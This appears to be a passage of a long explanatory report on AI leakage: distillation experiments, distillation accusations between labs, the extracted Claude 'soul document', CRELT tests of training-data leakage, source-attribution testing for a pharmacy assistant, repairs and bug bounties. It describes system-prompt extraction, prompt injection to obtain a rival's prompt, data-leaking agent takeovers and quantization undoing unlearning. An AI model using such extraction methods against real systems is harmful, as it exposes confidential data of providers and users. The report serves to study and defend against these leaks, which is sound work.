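Nie and colleagues then tested whether hiding scores prevents a model's abilities from being copied. They trained the small model on school maths, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and tried three ways of transferring this gain to a copy of the original. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

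| What the copy learned from | Share of the gain recovered | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top few scores for each token | 12% | About 9% |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 56% | About 27% |
| Written solutions | 96% | About 43% |

Ordinary text, which every chat service has to provide, was by far the best source. Even the copy that learned from all the scores closed 99% of the gap in token probabilities but recovered little more than half of the gain. How closely a copy matches a model's probabilities at each step is therefore a poor measure of whether it can do the same work. The experiment used a tiny model, and the copy started from the same point as the original, which probably made the transfer easier.

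### Imitating what a model does

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, as in the last row of that table. It transfers behaviour, and the new model works out its own parameters. The relevant measurement is how often the two models give the same answer to a set $U$ of fresh inputs:

$$A=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{1}\left[M_{\text{copy}}(u)=M_{\text{original}}(u)\right]$$

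The copy must be tested on new inputs because it may have memorized the answers it was trained on. Equal ability doesn't imply high agreement, since two models can both score 80% on an exam but miss different questions.

*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copied models agreed with the originals on one narrow skill, judging the quality of other models' answers. Companies use such judges to compare products and to train new models. The researchers asked large models to score answers from 1 to 10, then trained small models on those scores and on comparisons inferred from them. A judge that gives one answer an 8 and another a 5, for example, would presumably pick the first in a direct comparison. The table shows how often a copy with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with three of the originals on one of the two datasets.

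| Original judge | Same score | Within one point | Same choice between two answers | Same ranking of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

The abstract reports up to 73.3% accuracy for scoring, but this counts any score within one point as correct. The copy gave exactly the same score in 54.0% of cases at best.

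The 87.0% for choosing between two answers is more impressive than it looks, because large judges are not fully consistent themselves. Across the judges and datasets the researchers examined, the choices implied by a judge's scores matched its direct choices only 88.7% of the time on average.

Not all of that agreement comes from copying, however. If two unrelated judges each pick the better answer 90% of the time and make their errors independently, they agree in

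$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of cases. The paper's main comparisons are with other ways of copying the same judge, and even training on randomly chosen questions reached 82.9% for DeepSeek. Comparing the copy with a judge that had never seen DeepSeek's scores would show how much the copying added.

The copy does not contain the original's parameters, whatever that comparison showed. The original, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has about 1.6 trillion, nearly a thousand times as many as the copy. The copy also reproduces only one skill, and we can't tell from agreement on scores whether it could write a program or answer a question about ibuprofen.

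### Accusations between companies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could produce, so the pattern would be hard to spot by checking accounts one at a time.

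*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a second-hand summary, attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures are consistent with the overall total. DeepSeek, which headlines often name first, accounts for under 1% of it. According to the same summary, DeepSeek's exchanges targeted reasoning.

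The Hacker News (2026) and Fortune (2026) repeat the figures of 16 million and 24,000, but both took them from Anthropic, so neither is independent confirmation. Both also use stronger legal language than Anthropic did. The Hacker News writes of "illegally" extracting capabilities, and Fortune of an alleged violation of corporate law. Anthropic wrote "illicitly", and the breaches it specified were of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also describes distillation in general as a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models.

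An accusation like this has three parts that need separate proof. The first is that certain accounts sent the requests, which Anthropic can count in its own logs. The second is that those accounts belonged to the companies Anthropic named. Payment records or network addresses might show this, though according to the summary the accounts used commercial proxy services, which would obscure the connection. The third is that the companies trained models on the answers. Direct evidence would be in their training data, which Anthropic doesn't have. A large number of systematic requests makes training a likely purpose, but a company might also collect answers to test its own products against Claude. The accusation doesn't imply that anyone obtained Claude's parameters.

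### Similar answers and borrowed names

People often try to fill the gap in the third part by pointing to the accused company's model. Zhao and colleagues mention models that respond and identify themselves much as a leading commercial model does, and acknowledge that some of the resulting accusations are disputed.

Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of copying because they can have many innocent causes. The models may have learned from the same web pages, and correct answers to a maths problem should agree anyway. Shared mistakes, especially odd ones, are better evidence, but both models could have learned them from the same source.

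Output that names another developer as the model's maker is not much better evidence. In the system-prompt experiment described earlier, 11 of 41 commercial models produced such output. A model that does this was probably trained on text in which an assistant introduces itself as another company's product, and plenty of such text is public. GPT4All, one of the datasets that Sun and colleagues used, pairs about 437,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that trained on it would be training on OpenAI's outputs even if it had never had an OpenAI account. Conversely, a company that had deliberately copied a rival could remove the rival's name from the answers before training, so a correct name doesn't rule out copying.

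The provider could get firmer evidence by preparing in advance, as with canaries. Suppose it picks twenty obscure questions that each have two equally good answers, and flips a coin for each to decide which answer the suspicious accounts will receive. If the rival's next model prefers the chosen answer in all twenty cases, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a million. The provider would have to keep the chosen answers from its other customers, who might publish them where the rival could collect them innocently.

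## How can a tester tell which source a leaked passage came from?

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss asked the model for its system prompt. The model listed a section called "soul_overview". When he asked for that section, he received an account of Claude's character and values, about 14,000 tokens in the version he eventually published. The text came from a real Anthropic document in the model's training data, not from its system prompt.

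The tester could not have identified the source from the wording. He needed several kinds of evidence, each to answer a different question.

### The "soul document"

Weiss knew that recent Claude models often made up sections at the start of their system prompts, so he checked by generating the answer ten times. The only change was one missing parenthesis, according to his account quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* (Willison, 2025). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Reddit users also got snippets with identical wording.

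This is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing the text. A model that gave each token it chose a probability of 99% would repeat a 1,000-token passage exactly only about once in 23,000 tries. To repeat itself as closely as Claude did, a model must give every token a probability very close to 100%, as it does when it copies from its context or recites memorised text. This holds only if the software picks tokens partly at random. If it always picks the most likely token, even invented text will come back unchanged.

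Weiss could not tell from repetition whether Claude was copying the text from its context or reciting it from training, since both give stable text. The consistency scores for system prompts have the same weakness. The ten repetitions also don't prove that the published version was accurate throughout. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, Weiss had several instances of Claude reconstruct the full document together. The combined text will look more consistent than the separate answers behind it.

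The next clue was that the text did not appear in the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its apps and was too long to have been part of it. Judging by a comparison in *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), the published prompt for Opus 4.5 had roughly 3,500 tokens at most, so the soul document was about four times as long.

But a published prompt may not be the only one in use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A passage can therefore be missing from the published prompt and still be in the context.

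A later case shows that these explanations can be hard to tell apart. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to unpublished blocks of text in its context. Willison accepted this explanation, which is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the model's own answer. The model could also have learned the rules in training.

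A tester could send the model an API request with no system prompt, no tools and no earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's page, updates to its app prompts don't apply to the API. If the model still produced the same text, it would almost certainly have come from the parameters, though the provider might add instructions of its own.

Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, confirmed that the extracted text of the soul document was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts. She called most of the extractions "pretty faithful to the underlying document" but added that they weren't always completely accurate, and she did not identify which sentences the model had got right.

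On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published the full document as a constitution. Outsiders could then compare the extraction with an official text, but not with the version it came from. Askell had said in December that the company was still revising the document. Two Anthropic employees who shared *Claude's new constitution* on a forum wrote that the constitution contained almost all of the soul document's content but was more than twice as long.

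The two versions differ in their first sentence. Both say that Anthropic trains Claude, but the extracted version gives the company's mission as developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives it as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition" to a new kind of AI. Anthropic may have rewritten the sentence, or Claude may have recited it wrongly. A tester would need the version that Anthropic used in training to tell which happened.

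A match between the extraction and the text Anthropic later published is more informative than a difference. If a distinctive sentence appears in both, it was almost certainly in the earlier document, because the model couldn't have copied a text that Anthropic had not yet published. A sentence that appears only in the extraction may be the model's mistake or an accurate copy of something Anthropic later cut.

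A leaked passage may also come from another training text. Anthropic has Claude write training data based on the constitution, including material to help the model learn and understand it. If the company used the earlier document in the same way, Opus 4.5 may have learned some of that document's wording from paraphrases. Both versions are now on the web, so a newer model that recites them could have learned them there.

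### Counting only what was not in the input

Weiss could not see everything the model received. Researchers who run the model themselves can record its whole input and check whether a leaked item was already there. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) bases a test called CRELT on this principle, to find out how much training data a model discloses during a conversation when it also has a retrieval store.

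The researchers used three open models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, all trained on The Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from Enron. They took 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from a full copy of the Enron emails as targets. They then filled the retrieval store with 200,000 passages from Wikipedia and searched all the underlying text for the targets. They found 65 strings that looked like email addresses, such as "folding@home", and 14 that looked like phone numbers, mostly book numbers. None was a target, so the retriever could not have supplied any of the targets.

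A leaked address could have come from the user's messages. Each conversation had ten turns, and in the main experiment the first message was the opening of a real Enron email, with an average of 3.9 target addresses in its header. The other nine messages prompted the model to write contact details. If the model repeated an address from the header, nobody could tell whether it had copied the address from the message or reproduced it from its training data.

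The researchers therefore counted an item only if it was missing from everything the model received at that turn. Let $O_t$ be the targets in the model's reply at turn $t$, and $I_t$ the targets in its input, which consists of the current message, any retrieved passages and whatever the system has kept of the conversation. The items that count at turn $t$ are

$$P_t=\{\,g\in O_t:\ g\notin I_t,\ g\notin O_1\cup\dots\cup O_{t-1}\,\}$$

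The last condition prevents the same item from counting twice. If a customer types a nurse's address into the pharmacy's chat and the assistant repeats it, the address doesn't count. Suppose the assistant then writes a pharmacist's address at turn 2 that appears nowhere in its input, and repeats that address at turn 5. The pharmacist's address counts once. If the assistant also produces a new phone number at turn 7, and both details are real, the total for the conversation is two.

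In the main experiment, between 29% (for Pythia-12B) and 53% (for GPT-J) of the matches were already in the input. Without the rule, a tester who searched the replies for real Enron addresses would have counted all of these as memorised. In another experiment, where the messages contained no targets, only 12 of 11,644 matches were in the input. The size of the error depends on what the attacker types, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed percentage.

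The rule can also undercount memorised addresses, because it discards any address that the model both received and remembered. This is reasonable when the aim is to avoid false claims of memorisation.

An item that passes the rule may still be a guess. Most Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model can construct an address from an employee's name. When the system used retrieval and kept the whole conversation, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have come from names or other words in the input or the reply.

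To test how much of the result guessing could explain, the researchers wrote a simple program that built Enron addresses from the names in each conversation. Between 2.5% and 3.8% of the program's new addresses were real, compared with 37% to 43% of the new Enron addresses that the models wrote. The researchers also calculated that somebody who had the first six digits of a phone number right and guessed the last four would hit a real number 4% to 7% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for the models. Guessing of this kind therefore explains only a small part of the result. Khaderi and colleagues still decline to call every counted item memorised, which seems right, since a model can guess better than their program.

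### Why retrieval reduced the leakage

The table gives the average number of counted items per conversation. With "cleared" history, the model received only the current message and any retrieved passages at each turn, while "full" history added everything earlier in the conversation.

| Model | Retrieval | Cleared history | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Off | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-J-6B | On | 0.13 | 0.64 |
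| Pythia-6.9B | Off | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | On | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | Off | 1.87 | 1.57 |
| Pythia-12B | On | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval cut the leakage of training data by 74% to 83% when the history was cleared, but by only 26% to 38% when the model kept it.

Zeng and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024 with single questions. When they added passages from Wikipedia, one attack extracted 2 private email addresses instead of 245. In a second attack, which gave the model the openings of training texts, successful completions fell from 213 to 70. They concluded that adding retrieval data reduced leaks of training data more than adding random noise or a cautious system prompt.

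Khaderi and colleagues tested whether the reduction came from the model using the retrieved facts instead of its memory. They replaced the two passages that the retriever would have chosen with two random passages of the same length from the same store. With cleared history, the random passages produced 91%, 96% and 99.5% of the reduction for the three models, so the retrieved facts explain little of it. For GPT-J, retrieval lowered the average by 0.38 items, and random text alone lowered it by about 0.35.

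So nearly all of the protection came from adding text, whatever the text was about. This is probably because a model is most likely to reproduce a training passage when its input resembles what came before that passage in training, and adding 240 words of Wikipedia makes the input less similar. The control makes this the best available explanation for the fall from 245 to 2 as well, particularly since Zeng and colleagues had found that random characters before the question reduced extraction in that attack. The explanation isn't proven, because nobody ran the new control on their original system and the two studies count leaks differently.

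With full history, the random passages produced between 47% and 78% of the reduction. These results varied too much between runs to show whether the content of the retrieved passages added anything.

With retrieval on, keeping all earlier turns also multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping only the previous turn raised leakage to the full-history level or slightly above. Part of the increase could be better guessing, since a longer history contains more names. But when the researchers excluded every address that the model could have built from visible words, full history still multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.4.

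Pythia-12B without retrieval is the table's one exception, leaking less with full history than with cleared history. Much of this difference comes from the counting rule, which excludes items already in the input. Full history keeps the email header in the input for all ten turns, so its addresses never count. Cleared history drops the header after the first turn, so an address from it can count if the model first produces it later. When the researchers included items that were in the input, leakage was about 10% higher with full history.

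These are older models of at most 12 billion parameters, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so the percentages may not carry over to the pharmacy's product. The control still matters when a tester looks for a source by removing it. If a passage appears more often after the tester switches off retrieval, the shorter context may be the reason, so a fair comparison would put unrelated text of the same length in place of the retrieved text.

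### Comparing the answer with and without a passage

CRELT ignores any text that was in the input. A pharmacy checking whether its retrieval store leaked needs to examine that text, but the model might have written the same passage even if it hadn't been in the input.

Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a model that supplies John Doe's address when a user asks for it. A retrieved document contains the address, but the model's parameters may contain it too. A tester can remove the address from the document and ask again. If the model still gives the same address, the parameters must have contained it already.

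Their measure, *context influence*, compares the probability of the same output in the two situations. If $c$ is the whole context, $c\setminus d$ the context without passage $d$, and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the tokens of the answer, then

$$\tau(d)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big|\log p_\theta(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid c\setminus d,\,y_{<t})\Big|$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose the pharmacy's retriever fetches a stock list that contains both a standard warning and a confidential price, and the assistant reproduces both. Here are made-up probabilities for one token of each, with natural logarithms.

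| Token | Probability with the stock list | Without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "children", after "keep out of the sight and reach of" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| "17", after "we pay £4." | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

The stock list made the price token 90 times as likely but hardly affected the warning token, so only the price is good evidence that the list leaked. A test that compares outputs with stored documents would treat the two tokens alike, because both match the list.

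Flemings and colleagues criticise two earlier studies of retrieval stores for counting every match as a leak from the store. The criticism fits the experiment by Zeng and colleagues well, because they used Enron emails that may have been in the models' training data. It is less fair to the other study, *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, which used recent Wikipedia articles in one of its tests to avoid this problem.

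To show that the distinction matters in practice, Flemings and colleagues compared two models of the same size and similar design on questions about medical research. The context for each question was an abstract from PubMed, a database of medical papers. GPT-Neo 1.3B had trained on PubMed abstracts and OPT 1.3B had not. Each model wrote 1,000 answers of up to 50 tokens.

| Measure | GPT-Neo (trained on abstracts) | OPT (not trained on them) |
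|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least half their tokens copied from the abstract | 54 | 47 |
| Answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 | 268 | 251 |
| Average context influence | 38.8 | 45.7 |

GPT-Neo leaked more of the context than OPT when leakage was measured by matching, but less when it was measured by context influence. OPT's higher context influence is expected, because it has to get the information from the abstract. If OPT's answers used all 50 tokens, its score means that the abstract changed the probability of a typical token by a factor of about 2.5.

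The differences in matching here are small enough to be due to chance. They were much clearer when the models were set to rely more heavily on the context. 622 of GPT-Neo's answers then passed the ROUGE-L threshold, compared with 494 of OPT's, while OPT still had the higher influence score. A more serious doubt is that PubMed may not explain the whole gap in influence scores, because OPT may respond more to any context. One of the paper's tables gives OPT a score about 9% higher than GPT-Neo's on news articles, compared with 18% higher on the abstracts, though another table gives the two models equal scores on the news.

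The measure ignores whether the difference is positive or negative, so a passage that made a token 90 times *less* likely would also score 4.5. A tester looking for the source should therefore keep the sign. Duplicates can also hide a leak. If the retriever fetched two copies of the stock list, removing one would barely change the probabilities, so each copy would seem to have had no influence.

The researchers warn that a low score doesn't mean private text is safe, since the score may be low only because the model had already learned the text. Their method also needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which closed services don't normally provide.

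### A full test of the pharmacy's assistant

The pharmacy rents its model through an API, which may not return probabilities. It can still estimate the same kind of difference by running the assistant many times with a passage in the context and many times without it, and counting the results.

Suppose a customer posts a screenshot in which the assistant writes that it must not suggest a dose for anyone under sixteen unless a pharmacist has checked the customer's notes for allergies. The pharmacy's system prompt and the internal guidance in its retrieval store both contain this rule, and the assistant may have saved it in the customer's notes after an earlier chat. A professional body might also have published the same wording on the web, where the provider could have collected it for training.

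The pharmacy should first check the log of that request. If the rule is not in the recorded context, the model either reproduced it from its training data or made it up. If the log shows only one copy, that copy is the likely source, but the model might have written the rule without it.

The tester sets up a private copy of the assistant with the same version of the model and an invented customer. She puts a different random code beside each copy of the rule, in the system prompt, the customer's notes and the internal guidance. If the assistant writes the rule with one of the codes, she knows which copy it used for that answer.

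Often it will leave the code out, so she also runs the assistant with each source removed in turn. She replaces the removed source with unrelated text of the same length and starts a new conversation for every run. She must also restore the customer's notes each time, because the assistant might save an answer containing the code from the guidance, and in a later run that code would come from memory.

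Finally, she sends the customer's question to the bare model through the API, with no system prompt, notes or retrieved passages. She sends it once alone and once with enough unrelated text to match the length of the usual context.

The table shows how often the rule might appear in 100 runs of each kind, using invented numbers. The bare-model column covers the runs with unrelated text.

| Code seen beside the rule | Everything present | No system prompt | No memory | No retrieval | Bare model | What it implies |
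|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 60 | 0 | 58 | 63 | 0 | The system prompt supplied the rule |
| Memory | 60 | 61 | 0 | 57 | 0 | The customer's notes supplied it |
| Guidance | 60 | 59 | 62 | 0 | 0 | The retrieval store supplied it |
| Any of the three | 60 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 0 | At least two copies in the context can supply it |
| Guidance | 60 | 0 | 59 | 0 | 0 | The store supplied it, but only because of something in the system prompt |
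| None | 60 | 62 | 57 | 61 | 59 | The parameters can supply it without any copy in the context |

In the fourth row, removing one copy makes no difference because the model can use another. The tester has to remove the sources in pairs to find out which copies are enough to produce the leaked passage.

The fifth row could arise if the system prompt told the assistant to quote the internal guidance whenever someone asks about children. Without that instruction the model would paraphrase, so the rule's exact wording would disappear even though it came from the store. A tester who relied on removal alone would wrongly conclude that the system prompt was a source of the wording, a mistake the code prevents.

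The same problem can affect the first row if the tester sees no code. Suppose the system prompt only mentioned a policy on children's doses and the model filled in the wording from its training. Removing the prompt would again make the rule disappear, so the tester needs to confirm that the removed text contained the rule.

Results may not match any row exactly. If the bare model produced the rule in 20 runs and the complete assistant in 60, the parameters alone could supply the wording, but something in the context made it more likely. The removals show whether the model can produce the rule without a given source, while the codes identify the source of an individual answer. Even in the last row, a code beside the rule in one answer would show that the assistant had copied that answer from the context.

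With 100 runs of each kind and a rate of about 60%, a difference of up to 14 percentage points could easily be chance. If the rule never appears in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, which could matter if thousands of customers use the assistant every day.

### Training data need a canary in advance

The tester can edit the context before every run, but she can't remove a document from the parameters. The provider could retrain the model without the document, as researchers have done with small models, but retraining a large model for each disputed passage would be far too expensive.

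A tester can query the bare model to show that the wording comes from the parameters, but this won't show which of several published copies the model learned it from. Adding a code to one copy now would not help, because the model has already finished training.

The professional body could have put a different random code in each version before the provider collected it. If the model later produced one of those codes beside the rule, the body would know which version the wording came from, unless someone had copied the code elsewhere. The absence of a code would prove little, because a model can learn a rule without learning the random string next to it.

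A company that fine-tunes a model can also test the original model for comparison. If the pharmacy's fine-tuned model regularly produced a distinctive passage and the original never did under the same conditions, the passage probably came from the chats used for fine-tuning.

### What an outsider can still conclude

The customer with the screenshot can't remove the system prompt or read the logs. But if she knows which model the pharmacy uses, she can ask it the same question through the provider's API, without the pharmacy's instructions. If the model still writes the rule, she can't claim that those instructions leaked. If it doesn't, the rule more likely came from the application's context, though she may have tested a different version of the model from the pharmacy's.

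She can also ask the question from a new account with no saved notes. If the rule still appears, her notes weren't needed to produce it. Dates can also rule out a source. If the assistant correctly gives a detailed stock count that the pharmacy made yesterday, and training finished months ago, the count must have reached the model through the context. The customer still can't tell whether the retriever or another tool supplied it.

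An outsider who supplies a document can do better by putting a random code in it. For example, the wholesaler could put one in the brochure he sends to the pharmacy. If the assistant later produced the code in a conversation where he hadn't entered it, he would know that text from his brochure had reached the model. He would still need the pharmacy's logs to learn whether the text came from the retrieval store or from the assistant's saved notes.

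For ordinary names and numbers, an outsider often can't tell whether a leak occurred. In the main CRELT experiment, only 18% to 28% of the new strings that looked like email addresses were real Enron addresses. Someone without the list of targets could not have told which ones were real.

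## What follows from knowing which target leaked?

Suppose a visitor to the pharmacy's website asks about blood-pressure tablets, and the assistant replies that a Mrs Patel collected 30 tablets of ramipril on 3 May. The system prompt forbids the assistant to discuss other customers, so the developers blame the prompt. They write a stricter rule, repeat the visitor's question, get a refusal and close the case.

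In fact, the record came from the retrieval store. A staff member had saved a list of collections in a folder that the retriever searches whenever any visitor asks a question. The next week, a differently worded question retrieved the list again, and the assistant output another line of it. The developers could have identified the file from the retrieval log and moved it within minutes.

They could also have concluded that the provider had trained its model on the pharmacy's chats. They would then have asked the provider to remove data it never had, and left the list in the folder.

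### Repairs for each target

| Target | Main harm | First step | Lasting repair | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Exposed passwords, help for later attacks, copied work | Revoke any passwords or keys in it | Move secrets and permission checks into ordinary software | The developer |
| Other hidden context | Exposed private details or reasoning | Shut off the tool, log or cache that exposed it | Send tools less data, and separate customers' caches | The developer for notes and tools, the provider for caches and reasoning |
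| Retrieved data | Exposed confidential documents | Take the documents out of the search | Check permissions before retrieval | Whoever runs the store |
| Training data | Exposed private facts, copied works | Filter the model's answers | Retrain without the text, or train the model to suppress it | The provider |
| Parameters | Loss of the model itself | Close the route the thief used | Tighter control of storage and of what the API returns | The provider |

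If a leaked prompt contained a password, the developer has to revoke it and keep its replacement where the model can't read it, because rewriting the prompt doesn't disable the password. The same goes for secrets in hidden reasoning. After Panfilov and colleagues recovered API keys from published logs, the providers could fix the flaw, but somebody still had to revoke the keys.

For a retrieval store, the order of the steps matters. Let $A(u)$ be the set of documents that user $u$ may read, and $\mathrm{sim}(q,d)$ the similarity between the question $q$ and a document $d$. The retriever should return

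$$R(q,u)=\text{the } k \text{ documents } d\in A(u) \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{sim}(q,d)$$

A visitor's $A(u)$ contains the leaflets but not the list of collections, so no wording of the question can bring the list into the context. If the application instead searches everything and tells the model to withhold some of it, its safety depends on the model obeying. A filter on the answers can miss disguised text, as the experiments with tampered models showed. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that in systems shared by several customers, an attacker may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even when authentication works.

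The software must also look up $A(u)$ at the time of the request. If it copied the permissions when it first indexed a document, an employee who has since lost access could still retrieve that document. This repair would not have stopped the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the victim was allowed to read the confidential documents. To prevent that kind of attack, the operator has to control where the application can send data.

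Memorised text is harder to remove. A filter can block an answer that matches a protected passage, but the passage stays in the parameters, and a user may still extract it in altered form. Retraining works only if the provider also finds near-duplicates of the passage, as the deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed.

*Unlearning* is a cheaper approach, in which the provider trains the finished model a little further to make it forget chosen material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that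 rounding often erased the change. A provider that claims to have removed a text should therefore repeat the extraction test on every version it distributes.

A provider can't take back leaked parameters once others have copied them. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people already had their own copies. A stolen model keeps working even after the provider retires its own copy, whereas a stolen password stops working once the provider revokes it.

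Someone who steals the parameters can also run the model without the provider's output filter, because the filter is separate software. The theft can therefore expose memorised training text that customers could not get from the API.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and leaking it does serious damage only if the developer had already made a mistake, such as putting a password in it or relying on the model to enforce permissions. Keeping the wording secret would not help much, because an attacker can work out many of the rules by using the application.

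In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's system prompt gives a daily transaction limit of 5,000 dollars. OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit could get around it, but that depends on where the bank enforces it. If the bank's payment software rejects transfers over the limit, a customer who reads the prompt gains almost nothing. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer might talk the assistant into a larger transfer without ever having read the prompt. In the second case, the bank needs to fix its payment software, because hiding the prompt better wouldn't prevent such transfers.

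OWASP's 2026 edition keeps this advice. According to SC Media, developers should assume outsiders can discover the hidden context, and should never make it the only control on what users may do. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, go further and publish their prompts.

The case for secrecy is partly commercial. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers increasingly treat system prompts and tool definitions as intellectual property. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, an American company that makes a medical assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used prompt injection to try to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt, which OpenEvidence regarded as a trade secret.

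In the EU and the United States, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is not generally known and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer whose only protection is a line telling the model not to repeat its instructions may struggle to show that it took such steps. EU law also generally lets people learn a secret by observing and testing a product on the market, unless they are under a valid duty not to. A competitor who reconstructed the pharmacy's prompt from the assistant's ordinary answers might therefore be in a stronger legal position than one who extracted the text by attacking the assistant.

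The other argument for secrecy is that a leaked prompt helps attackers. OWASP also accepts this argument, and describes an attacker who reads the prompt's prohibitions and then designs an injection to get past them. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* adds leaked tool descriptions, which contain no password but give an attacker the names and parameters of tools to target. The injection experiment by Li and colleagues is weak evidence for the same argument.

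OWASP seems right about security, because a developer who follows its advice can keep an application secure after a leak, while one who relies on secrecy can't. A leak can still do commercial harm, since a company may have spent months on a prompt that contains no passwords, and a competitor can copy that work for free. SecureFlag rates the security severity of exposed context from informational to critical, depending on what it contains and what relies on its secrecy. Somebody therefore has to read a leaked system prompt to judge how serious the leak is.

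### What laboratories pay people to report

Many companies run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The rules of a company's bounty show which leaks it regards as flaws it can fix.

An extracted prompt alone seldom qualifies for a bug bounty. OpenAI excludes the content of prompts and responses from its security bounty unless it can directly verify an additional effect on security. It also explicitly excludes answers in which the model only pretends to reveal secrets. Anthropic limits its security bounty to flaws in infrastructure and code, and excludes model responses, including hallucinations. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques for getting past the model's safeguards, so a prompt recited in a chat doesn't appear to fit there either. Under the criteria that Google (2023) published for its AI products,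 an extracted prompt counted only if it contained sensitive information, which agrees with OWASP's view.

OpenAI treats leaks of hidden reasoning differently. In March 2026, it opened a second bounty, for safety problems, which accepts model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the models' reasoning (OpenAI, 2026). Such a leak can expose OpenAI's own information, whereas the system prompt of an application built on its API usually belongs to a customer.

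Under Google's 2023 rules, a training-data finding qualified only if it reconstructed sensitive, non-public items. In the rules, this reconstruction was "also called membership inference", which confuses obtaining a text with detecting that it was in the training set. A researcher who could only show that a patient's record was in the training set might therefore have thought the finding qualified. OpenAI's security bounty has no regular category for extracted training data, but the company may in limited cases reward academic research on the disclosure of training data or weights.

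Google's criteria for model theft required the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, so a second model trained to imitate the first would not have counted. In October 2025, Google replaced these rules with a dedicated reward programme for AI, announced in Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), *How we're securing the AI frontier*. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers leaks of sensitive data and the exfiltration of model parameters but excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks in themselves. The top standard reward for a leak of sensitive data is 15,000 dollars. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* puts the maximum for model theft at 5,000 dollars.

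The companies also set conditions on evidence. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks in which somebody else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak the user's data, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A tester would need many tries to show this, because after five successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

OpenAI's security bounty rules require a researcher who comes across other people's data to stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete all copies. These rules protect the people concerned, but a researcher who follows them can prove only that a leak exists, not how large it is. The company has to work out the size from its own logs.

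### Memorised works in court

Under copyright law, what a provider has to do about a book its model can reproduce depends on whether the model's parameters count as a copy. If only an answer that reproduces the book is a copy, the provider can avoid making more copies by filtering its answers, but if the parameters are a copy too, it has to change the model.

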